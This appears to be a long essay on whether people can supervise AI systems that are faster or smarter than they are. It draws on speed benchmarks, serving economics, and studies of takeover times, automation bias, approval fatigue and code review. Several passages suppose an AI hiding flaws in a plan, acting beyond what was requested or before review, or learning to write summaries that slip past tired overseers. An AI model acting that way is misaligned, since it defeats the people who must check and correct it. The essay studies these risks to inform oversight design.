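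### Could there be a mind that people can't follow?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks the idea of a mind beyond human understanding is a mistake. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that the brain is a general-purpose computer, so it can run any program, limited only by speed and memory. He says people can extend both with technology, so if somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. As for software, Deutsch believes people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained.

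In *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes at length, Deutsch applies this to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If we lack speed or memory, Deutsch answers, computers can provide it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something else, he is claiming that people could never explain part of the world, which Deutsch considers little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

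A person who can follow simple written rules could in principle, with unlimited paper and patience, carry out any calculation that a computer can, including running an AI model by hand. If the model has 175 billion connections and each token requires one multiplication and one addition per connection, a person doing one operation per second, without sleep or errors, would need about 11,000 years to produce the first token. A page of text would take about five million years.

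Someone can apply the rules correctly without understanding what the symbols on the page are about. A participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book said that as a small child he could have learned the operations of Boolean logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing them and couldn't have worked out a step he had forgotten. Another participant called a limit on memory "effectively a qualitative limit", because it restricts which theories a person can entertain at all. People can hold only a handful of unrelated things in mind at once. Notes help with storage, but they may not be enough for someone to follow an argument that depends on seeing how fifty things fit together.

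Patel noted that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked Deutsch whether they could all have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, the obstacle is culture and motivation, and that they could learn the theory if they went through the necessary changes. Patel thought differences in cognitive ability were a simpler explanation. He also described a cat that worked out how to open a door by jumping from a countertop onto the handle. That looks like a guess followed by a test, which would make creativity a matter of degree. Deutsch attributed the cat's behavior to a sophisticated inherited program.

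If the ability to explain things comes in a single jump, and people have already made it, then no AI system can surpass people in the way that people surpass Vinge's dog. If the ability comes in degrees, there is no obvious reason to think people have reached the highest one. Nobody has settled this, and if there were something people could not explain, they would have trouble finding that out.

But a supervisor doesn't need to know the answer. Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually understand with better tools and perhaps faster brains. The people responsible for an AI system have only their current brains and a limited time to respond. In that time, a difference in speed and memory alone can be as hard to overcome as a difference in kind.

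### How far extra time can replace skill

A faster mind saves the same proportion of thinking time on every task, but a mind that finds a better method can save a proportion that grows with the size of the task. For example, a clerk looking for duplicates in a list of customers could compare every record with every other. Sorting the list first puts duplicates next to each other, which saves a larger proportion of the time on a longer list.

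| Records in the list | Steps when comparing all pairs | Steps when sorting first | Advantage of the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 500,000 | about 10,000 | 50 times |
| 1 million | about 500 billion | about 20 million | 25,000 times |
| 1 billion | about 5 × 10¹⁷ | about 30 billion | 17 million times |

If the clerk who compares all pairs works 1,000 times faster, he easily finishes the short list first, but on a list of a million he takes about 25 times as long as his slower colleague. Speed helps even less when each extra element doubles the number of possibilities to search. A machine 1,000 times faster can then handle only ten more elements in the same time, and one a million times faster only twenty more.

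Still, more time does improve results in many tasks, and researchers have measured by how much. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AI systems to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A system could play better either by training for longer or by searching more positions before each move. Jones found that a system given ten times as much computing in training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computing during play, until there was no search left to remove. Within that range, a less trained system could match a better trained one by thinking for longer before each move.

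Language models now make a similar exchange by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, made a fairly small model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gains levelled off after about six additions, and adding more could send the model into repetitive loops, much as Vinge predicted for minds that never grow. Gema, Hägele, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found tasks where longer reasoning made answers worse. When a question about counting an apple and an orange also contained irrelevant probabilities, some models became less reliable as they reasoned for longer, because they had more chances to work the probabilities into the answer.

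Where the curve flattens depends on the model and the task, so these experiments don't reveal a general ceiling. A simple calculation shows why there is often one anyway. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts will produce at least one success about 63% of the time, and five hundred will do so more than 99% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, five hundred attempts will succeed only about 0.05% of the time. If the chance is zero, because the solution needs an idea the system can't have, more attempts won't help. The system must also be able to recognise the right answer, or it can't choose among the five hundred it produces.

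This makes speed and quality partly interchangeable. A system with a speed ratio of 1,000 can think about a question for 100 times as long as a person would and still answer ten times sooner. To its supervisors, it may look like a system that is smarter than a person but only ten times as fast, and that is roughly accurate for problems where extra thought helps.

### What people can check afterwards

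The two advantages call for different kinds of checking. Suppose a water company has an AI system that plans about as well as an experienced engineer, but 1,000 times faster. In one hour, it rewrites the maintenance plan for a city's whole network, which would have taken an engineer 1,000 hours. If checking a plan takes a tenth as long as writing it, five engineers can check this one in 20 hours each, or two and a half working days, and the maintenance can wait that long. If the system kept a full record of its reasoning, the engineers can find a mistake the same way they would find a colleague's.

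The delay works because the system stops after an hour. If it ran around the clock, it would do 24,000 hours of engineering a day. Checking that would take 2,400 hours, so the company would need 300 engineers. The assumption that checking takes a tenth of the time also holds only for honest work. A system trying to hide something in the plan would have had the equivalent of half a working year to do so, and finding it might take longer than writing the plan did. But a patient person could devise the same sort of trick, and people do uncover such tricks, given time.

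Now suppose the system is no faster than an engineer but much smarter. It spends a month designing a new schedule for the network's 400 valves, and in trials the schedule reduces leaks by a third. The engineers can read every setting, but they can't see why the settings work together or whether some unusual combination of drought and repairs would make them dangerous. If the danger depends on how 12 particular valves interact, there are about 3 × 10²² possible groups of 12. A computer that tested a million groups a second would need more than 900 million years to test them all. Giving the engineers ten years instead of one would hardly improve their chances of finding the danger unless they found a better way to search.

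Some of what a better mind produces is easy to check. If it finds the factors of a huge number, anyone with a computer can multiply them. If it writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can verify every step, even if no mathematician can see how anyone would have thought of it. The valve schedule can't be checked this way, because the engineers want to know that nothing will go wrong in any situation, including those they haven't imagined. They could ask the system to explain the schedule, and Deutsch would expect them to understand a good explanation eventually. But unless they can check the explanation independently, they are still trusting the system whose work they wanted to check.

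Finally, the better system could also be fast enough to revise the schedule every minute. It would then produce 1,440 schedules a day, and the engineers might never fully understand even one of them. If the water pressure fell near a hospital, they wouldn't be able to tell whether this was a fault or a brief dip before an improvement. Halting the system would leave them with a schedule designed for a minute that had already passed, and restoring last month's schedule might not suit the current levels in the storage tanks.

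In the response-window condition, the system's speed reduces the time people have to respond, while its being smarter increases the time they need to understand what is happening. A long enough delay can make up for the speed. But if there is no upper limit on the time people need to understand, no delay is long enough, and the engineers have to decide about the valves without knowing what the schedule was for.

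## Measurements of how fast current AI systems work

The speed ratio is easiest to measure for writing. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 79 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, at 97. Both were running at their most thorough setting.

Some services are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, could write up to 750 tokens per second on special chips, 14 times its standard speed. A small model called Celeris-1 topped the leaderboard at 1,663 tokens per second. The chip maker Cerebras (2026) reports more than 4,400 for GPT-OSS-120B, a medium-sized model, on its newest machine. The OpenAI and Cerebras figures come from companies that sell fast service. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para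 ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained how many requests reach the maximum speed.

A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so

words per minute = tokens per second × 0.75 × 60

GPT-6 Astra writes 79 tokens per second, or about 3,600 words per minute. A typical person types about 50 words per minute, speaks about 150 and silently reads about 240.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Times typing speed | Times speaking speed | Times reading speed |
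|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 3,600 | 71 | 24 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 4,400 | 87 | 29 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 34,000 | 680 | 230 | 140 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 75,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 310 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras | 4,400 | 198,000 | 4,000 | 1,300 | 830 |

A person would need 15 hours to read everything GPT-6 Astra writes in an hour at its ordinary speed. Erdil's typical large model of early 2024 wrote 50 tokens per second. The ordinary speed of leading models has less than doubled since then, but the Ultrafast service is 15 times as fast.

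Another way to compare people with machines is by how much information they process per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, whether people are typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. For example, an expert typist at 120 words per minute presses about ten keys per second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the preceding letters make it fairly predictable.

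*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate covers only differences that affect the task's outcome. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The rate therefore doesn't measure how much thinking goes into each choice. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 moves conveys about five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but may have been thinking hard the whole time. The rate also doesn't measure delay. Pressing a stop button conveys about one bit, but a supervisor may need more than a tenth of a second to decide to press it.

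### Fast tokens and slow answers

A model with a high token speed can still be slow to answer, because it may reason at length first. In the October listing by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 at its most thorough setting took 644 seconds, almost eleven minutes, to begin its answer. If it reasons at the same speed as it answers, it writes about 47,000 words in that time, which a person would need more than five hours to say aloud.

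GPT-6 Astra began answering after 2 seconds at its lowest setting, 38 seconds at its high setting and 237 seconds at its maximum. Its scores on the site's intelligence index were 43, 55 and 57. The maximum setting therefore scored two points higher than the high setting but took more than three minutes longer to begin answering. A user might accept that delay for a difficult proof but not for a reactor alarm.

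On longer tasks, token speed can be an even poorer guide to completion time. A later Artificial Analysis listing, from November, gives the average time per benchmark task. Beam 1.0, which writes about three times as fast as Solar Pro 4, took 1.9 minutes per task, while Solar Pro 4 took 63.5 minutes and scored lower. The five highest-scoring entries took between 14 and 42 minutes. The listing has no human times for the same tasks, so it can't be used to compare the systems' speed with people's.

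### What limits serial speed

A language model normally has to finish one token before it can start the next, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To produce a token, the chips also have to read the model's active connection strengths, called weights, from memory. For a single user, this sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / data read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read per second. A leading graphics chip, the kind that runs most AI models, reads about 8 terabytes per second. If a model needs 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, reading them takes 12.5 milliseconds, so one chip can produce at most 80 tokens per second.

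Splitting the weights among several chips shortens the time needed to read them, but the chips then have to exchange partial results before they can continue. If each token requires 200 sequential exchanges of 10 microseconds each, they add 2 milliseconds per token, no matter how many chips share the work.

| Chips running the model | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per chip |
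|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | none | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 1.25 ms | 2 ms | 308 | 31 |
| 100 | 0.125 ms | 2 ms | 471 | 4.7 |

In this example, a hundred chips run the model about six times as fast as one chip, but each token uses 17 times as much chip time. The table doesn't include the time the arithmetic takes.

Cerebras aims to reduce both delays by building a chip the size of a dinner plate and keeping the weights on it. The company gives the chip's memory bandwidth as 43.2 petabytes per second, about 5,400 times that of the graphics chip in the example, and calls memory bandwidth the determining factor in speed. Yet it claims only up to 30 times the output speed of systems that use graphics chips. Those systems combine several chips, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable, but the large gap between them suggests that other steps take up most of the time once memory is fast enough.

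Some techniques reduce the delay from generating tokens one at a time a little. For example, a small model can guess the next several tokens, and the large model can then check all the guesses in one pass. This helps most when the text is predictable. Larger models still tend to be slower because they need more computation and have to move more data (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*).

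Faster service also costs more per token because fewer customers share each chip. Once a chip has read the weights, it can use them to produce the next token for 50 customers in almost the same time as for one, so the provider can sell up to 4,000 tokens per second from the chip in the example instead of 80. But serving more customers at once eventually slows the service for each of them.

Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025), written for Epoch AI, models the trade-off between speed and cost. It searches for the arrangement of chips and customers that gives the highest serial speed at each cost per token, taking into account arithmetic, memory and the connections between chips. The maximum speed depends on the cost per token, so a user with an urgent task can pay more for faster output. OpenAI hadn't announced a price for Ultrafast when Diario TI reported on it.

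### Timed comparisons with people

A fair comparison of human and AI speed needs the same tasks and the same measure of quality. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, made such a comparison in *RE-Bench*, using seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making code run faster. It compared 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts with the work of AI agents at several time budgets. A budget could cover several shorter attempts, with only the best one counting.

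| Total time budget | Who did better |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents, with four times the human score |
| 8 hours | People, narrowly |
| 32 hours | People, with twice the score of the best agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. That gave them a large lead at two hours, but the experts made better use of additional time. The models are old, so the point where the experts overtook them is weak evidence about current systems. The design is still useful because a comparison at one time budget would not have shown the experts overtaking the agents.

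OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covered more ordinary work, such as legal briefs and engineering designs, from 44 occupations. Professionals compared the models' work with that of human experts without knowing which was which. OpenAI reported that leading models finished about 100 times faster than the experts. That figure includes only the models' running time, not the time people need to check the work, ask for changes and use the result.

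The same paper estimated how much that omission matters. An expert needed about 6.7 hours for an average task and about 1.8 hours to review an attempt at one. GPT-5 took around five minutes, which made it about 90 times as fast as the expert, and did at least as well in about 39% of cases. If someone reviews each attempt and keeps asking until one is good enough, they need 1/0.39, or about 2.6, attempts on average. Each attempt takes about 1.9 hours including the review, so the whole job takes 4.9 hours, which is only 1.4 times as fast as the expert working alone.

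Newer models should need fewer attempts. But even if every first attempt were good enough, the job would still take 1.9 hours, a speedup of only about 3.6 times over the expert. A much larger speedup would require people to review faster or stop reviewing.

Both ratios are correct. An employer who wants reliable work should use the lower one, but the ratio of 90 is more relevant to a supervisor worried about what an agent might do before anyone checks its work, because an agent that acts without approval doesn't wait for a review.

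Other studies estimate the time saved rather than measure it directly. Anthropic had Claude examine 100,000 real conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI. The estimates averaged 1.4 hours and implied an 80% time saving, or a fivefold speedup. The speedup doesn't account for time people spent outside the conversation, such as checking the answers, and nobody timed a person doing the same tasks without Claude.

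METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also compares estimated times with and without AI, using the messages people typed to work out how long they spent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The ratio of these times measures productivity rather than the agent's speed, because a slow agent that works for three hours while its user does something else can still save the user a lot of time.

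### What a time horizon measures

METR is better known for another measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. People often mistake the time horizon for the time an AI system can work by itself.

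A five-hour horizon means that the model has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model might finish one of them in 20 minutes, for a speed ratio of 15, or in two days, for a ratio of about 0.1, and its horizon would be the same either way.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours. Around that time, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that a typical stretch of work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that a stretch at the 99.9th percentile lasted a little over 45 minutes. The figures measure different things, and most users don't ask for five-hour tasks, so they are consistent with each other.

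A horizon can double without the model becoming any faster, for example because it makes fewer mistakes or recovers from more of them. A longer horizon still matters to supervisors, because an agent that can complete longer tasks can do more damage without help. But to estimate how long they have to respond, supervisors also need to know the elapsed time.

### How much time goes on waiting for people

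In *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers and colleagues studied how their employer, Anthropic, uses AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes their finding that Claude sessions consist of "around 80% idly waiting for human input". TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* specifies that the figure is for interactive sessions, so it doesn't cover agents that work without a person present.

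If people account for 80% of the elapsed time and the agent could do the same work without them, removing the wait would make a session at most

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 times as fast

By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would make the same session only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast if the person took as long as before. Removing the person from these sessions would therefore save far more time than any improvement in the chips.

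The proportional saving also grows as people withdraw from the work. If 80 minutes of a 100-minute session are spent waiting for people, halving the wait shortens the session to 60 minutes, a speedup of 1.67 times. Removing the remaining 40 minutes of waiting shortens it to 20 minutes, a further threefold speedup. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argue that this gives companies a growing incentive to hand the remaining human steps to AI.

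SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public collection of coding sessions from the University of Washington, provides an independent check. It covers about 665,000 steps by Claude and by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Waiting for people accounted for 91.6% of session time, though much of the waiting was in sessions that users left open for hours or days. With each wait limited to an hour, the share falls to 64.3%. *TraceLab* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports 92.3% without the limit and the same 64.3% with it.

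The table uses the figures from the public collection. A request runs from one user message to the agent's final response, so it includes no time spent waiting for people. The last two rows are calculated from the shares above them.

| | Whole session | Session, each wait capped at an hour | One request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a person | 91.6% | 64.3% | none |
| Model writing | 3.2% | 13.6% | 37.7% |
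| Tools running | 5.1% | 22.1% | 61.0% |
| Speedup from a model 14 times faster | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Speedup from removing the wait | 12 | 2.8 | none |

Even within a single request, the model spends less time writing than its tools spend on tasks such as searching files and running tests. A model 14 times faster, the speedup OpenAI claims for Ultrafast, would make the average request only about one and a half times as fast unless the tools also got faster.

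According to SyFI, half of the waits for another message lasted less than 1.4 minutes and nine in ten less than 15.2 minutes, so the 91.6% does not mean that people usually take hours to reply. But one in a hundred waits lasted more than 11 hours, probably because the user had gone home. The median session involved no wait, because it contained only one request. Someone who needs to stop an agent will often be there within a minute or two, but an agent that goes wrong overnight may have the equivalent of several working weeks before anyone returns.

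People may also be slow to answer because they are supervising other agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026, the interactive agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. If six agents finish at once and each needs ten minutes of the same engineer's attention, the last one waits 50 minutes before the engineer looks at it.

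Fast models can shorten some of the human steps too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses the service to respond to incidents. The model reads logs, analyses what happened, suggests further checks and helps prepare repairs, while engineers remain responsible for judgement and for deploying the repairs. This could reduce the time to notice and understand a problem from hours to minutes. Deciding would then take up a larger share of the response time, unless the engineers acted on an analysis they hadn't checked.

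Some of the waiting is also necessary, because agents still need people to correct their mistakes and supply information they lack. Within Anthropic, people intervened an average of 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

The fivefold gain from removing people is therefore an upper limit. In the 100-minute session, the agent needs 20 minutes if nobody steps in. But if half of the unsupervised sessions fail and have to be repeated with supervision, the average time is 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 minutes, a speedup of about 1.4. If more than 80% fail, leaving the agent alone takes longer on average than supervising it. These figures assume that a failed session only wastes time, which is roughly true when the agent writes a bad draft report but not when it deletes a customer database that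 has no backup.

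## Experiments on people who supervise fast machines

Supervising an agent helps only if the supervisor catches its mistakes in time to respond. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, first with dials, then with simulated aircraft and cars, and more recently with AI agents.

### Taking back control of a car

A person waiting with a finger on a button presses it about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. If there are several lights, each with its own button, the response takes longer, by a roughly constant amount each time the number of lights doubles. In both cases, the person knows beforehand what every signal means and what to do.

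In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator of an automated car on a motorway. The drivers either watched the road or read, and took back control when prompted, with no emergency. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26. If a manufacturer allows only the median time, half of drivers will have too little time to take over.

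In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control of automated cars and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average, though the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the warning included a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet. Because practice made drivers faster, these figures may be too low for people supervising very reliable machines, who may never have had to take over before.

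These studies generally measure the time until the driver grips the wheel, steers or brakes. Understanding the traffic takes longer, as Lu, Coster and de Winter showed in 2017. They played 34 people videos of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and say how fast each was going. People placed the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. By that measure, a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds will steer for some time before knowing which of the cars behind is catching up.

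People can also look straight at a danger without understanding that they need to act. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars, which Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018. Drivers supervised a highly reliable, partly automated car on a test track for half an hour while following another vehicle. That vehicle then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had explained the system's limitations and told the drivers that they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

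Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to handle the obstacle. If so, a camera that checks whether a supervisor is looking at the screen would miss this kind of failure. However, the experiment took place on a test track, where some drivers may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't let them get hurt.

### Losing track while watching

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with a harder job than the one it takes away. The machine handles the routine work, so the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. When the machine fails, typically in an unusual situation, the operator has to take over with weakened skills and outdated information.

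In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with a computer adviser that left them varying amounts of control, and then the adviser failed. Those who had relied on it heavily understood the situation less well and were slower to decide by themselves. People who had shared in the decisions lost less of their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the switch from working on the problem to passively receiving answers, because people who take part have to keep their own understanding of the situation up to date.

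People also find it hard to keep watching for rare signals. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The task was extremely dull and the signal faint. A loud alarm would have solved the problem, but someone has to decide beforehand what should set an alarm off.

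When a computer flags problems, people tend to stop looking for the ones it doesn't flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students with a mostly reliable computer aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. Students with the aid also often followed its advice when it was wrong, even though they had been trained to trust the gauges in front of them, which were correct. This tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence is called automation bias.

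The evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, some of it wrong. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate. A time limit didn't make this noticeably more common, but when it happened, the time limit seemed to pull the experts further towards the wrong answer. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

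In an experiment with logic puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that the most effective form of AI help depended on time pressure and on how readily a person accepted wrong advice in general. A supervisor may do well to accept the advice of a system that is usually right if checking it would take all the time available to respond.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The person who answers doesn't have to react within three seconds, as a driver taking back the wheel might, but can still make a bad decision.

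Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of such requests. A perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows they are capable of saying no, although they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because it is dangerous.

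The same article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared on the screen in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

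This looks like approval fatigue, where people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so an independent replication would be welcome.

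The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six that the check would have let through. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it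 allows any code in the script to run. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often review works. They suggest that more time wouldn't always have helped, because some requests lacked the information a careful person would need.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software workers and surveyed another 115. The workers said that how closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the task's importance, the possible consequences and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems shouldn't treat it as a sign of what the user wants.

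### People without technical training

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the person. The third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

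| | Person decides every action | AI model decides when to ask | Person writes rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each and still approved 40% of the unrequested ones. The AI model sent all seven of the unrequested actions to the person, but people approved 46% of them. People who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then said yes when asked.

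People may have approved some of the unrequested actions because they wanted them, rather than because they failed to catch them. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was unlikely to do much harm. Excluding that action, people who decided on everything approved about 32% of the unrequested actions instead of 40%. Someone who lets an assistant buy $12 of travel insurance may also just want the insurance. Preference is less likely to explain why a third of that group let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

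### Checking an agent's finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on checking AI-written code. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it contained an error that made an automatic test fail, and in the rest it contained an error that the test didn't catch. Participants knew from the instructions that passing the test didn't guarantee that everything worked.

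Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer time includes the repair, so it doesn't prove that spending longer helps people find errors. The advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors, and the beginners fixed 17%.

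A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent error came straight after a failed test, participants caught it in 12 out of 24 tasks. When they had completed one correct task in between, they caught it in one out of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern matches earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues. One person described checking the AI's work at first, deciding that it was doing a good job, and then letting it continue on its own.

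Experienced developers also use shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, including 12 from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These shortcuts are sensible ways to save time if the plan and the tests are good, but the silent errors in the Python experiment got past them.

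Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and working out the plan with it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, also found that developers steered and edited as they went instead of accepting the output as it was. Experiments that give participants a finished answer leave out most of this work, so they may underestimate what a good supervisor does over a whole project.

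### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a version of Bainbridge's argument for AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more text and take more actions than their users can follow, so users start to rely on shortcuts. They then get less practice at judging the work themselves, so they become worse at it and rely on the shortcuts more. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents could get worse too, because a tired supervisor approves confident, easily skimmed summaries and the next version of the agent learns to write more of them.

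The argument combines fatigue within a session, which might go away after a night's sleep, with a lasting loss of skill. The evidence is reasonably good for fatigue but weaker for lasting loss, and Mitchell and colleagues review other people's research rather than reporting a new experiment. They cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions, but brain scans taken during essay writing don't measure the ability to catch a dangerous command.

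A study of students by Balepur and colleagues comes closer. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) summarises its findings: coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them understanding the code less well, and their advantage largely disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. This weaker understanding would matter a great deal in an emergency, when somebody has to repair a system they never really learned. However, the study shows only that people learned less about one piece of code, not that they lost a skill they already had.

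The Python experiment roughly tests the views of both Mitchell and her critics. Frequent users of agents should catch fewer silent errors than occasional users if using agents wears people down, but more if people adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Dissanayake and colleagues found no clear relationship. This is weak evidence, because they tested only 36 people on a single day, and nobody knows how good the frequent users were before they started using agents.

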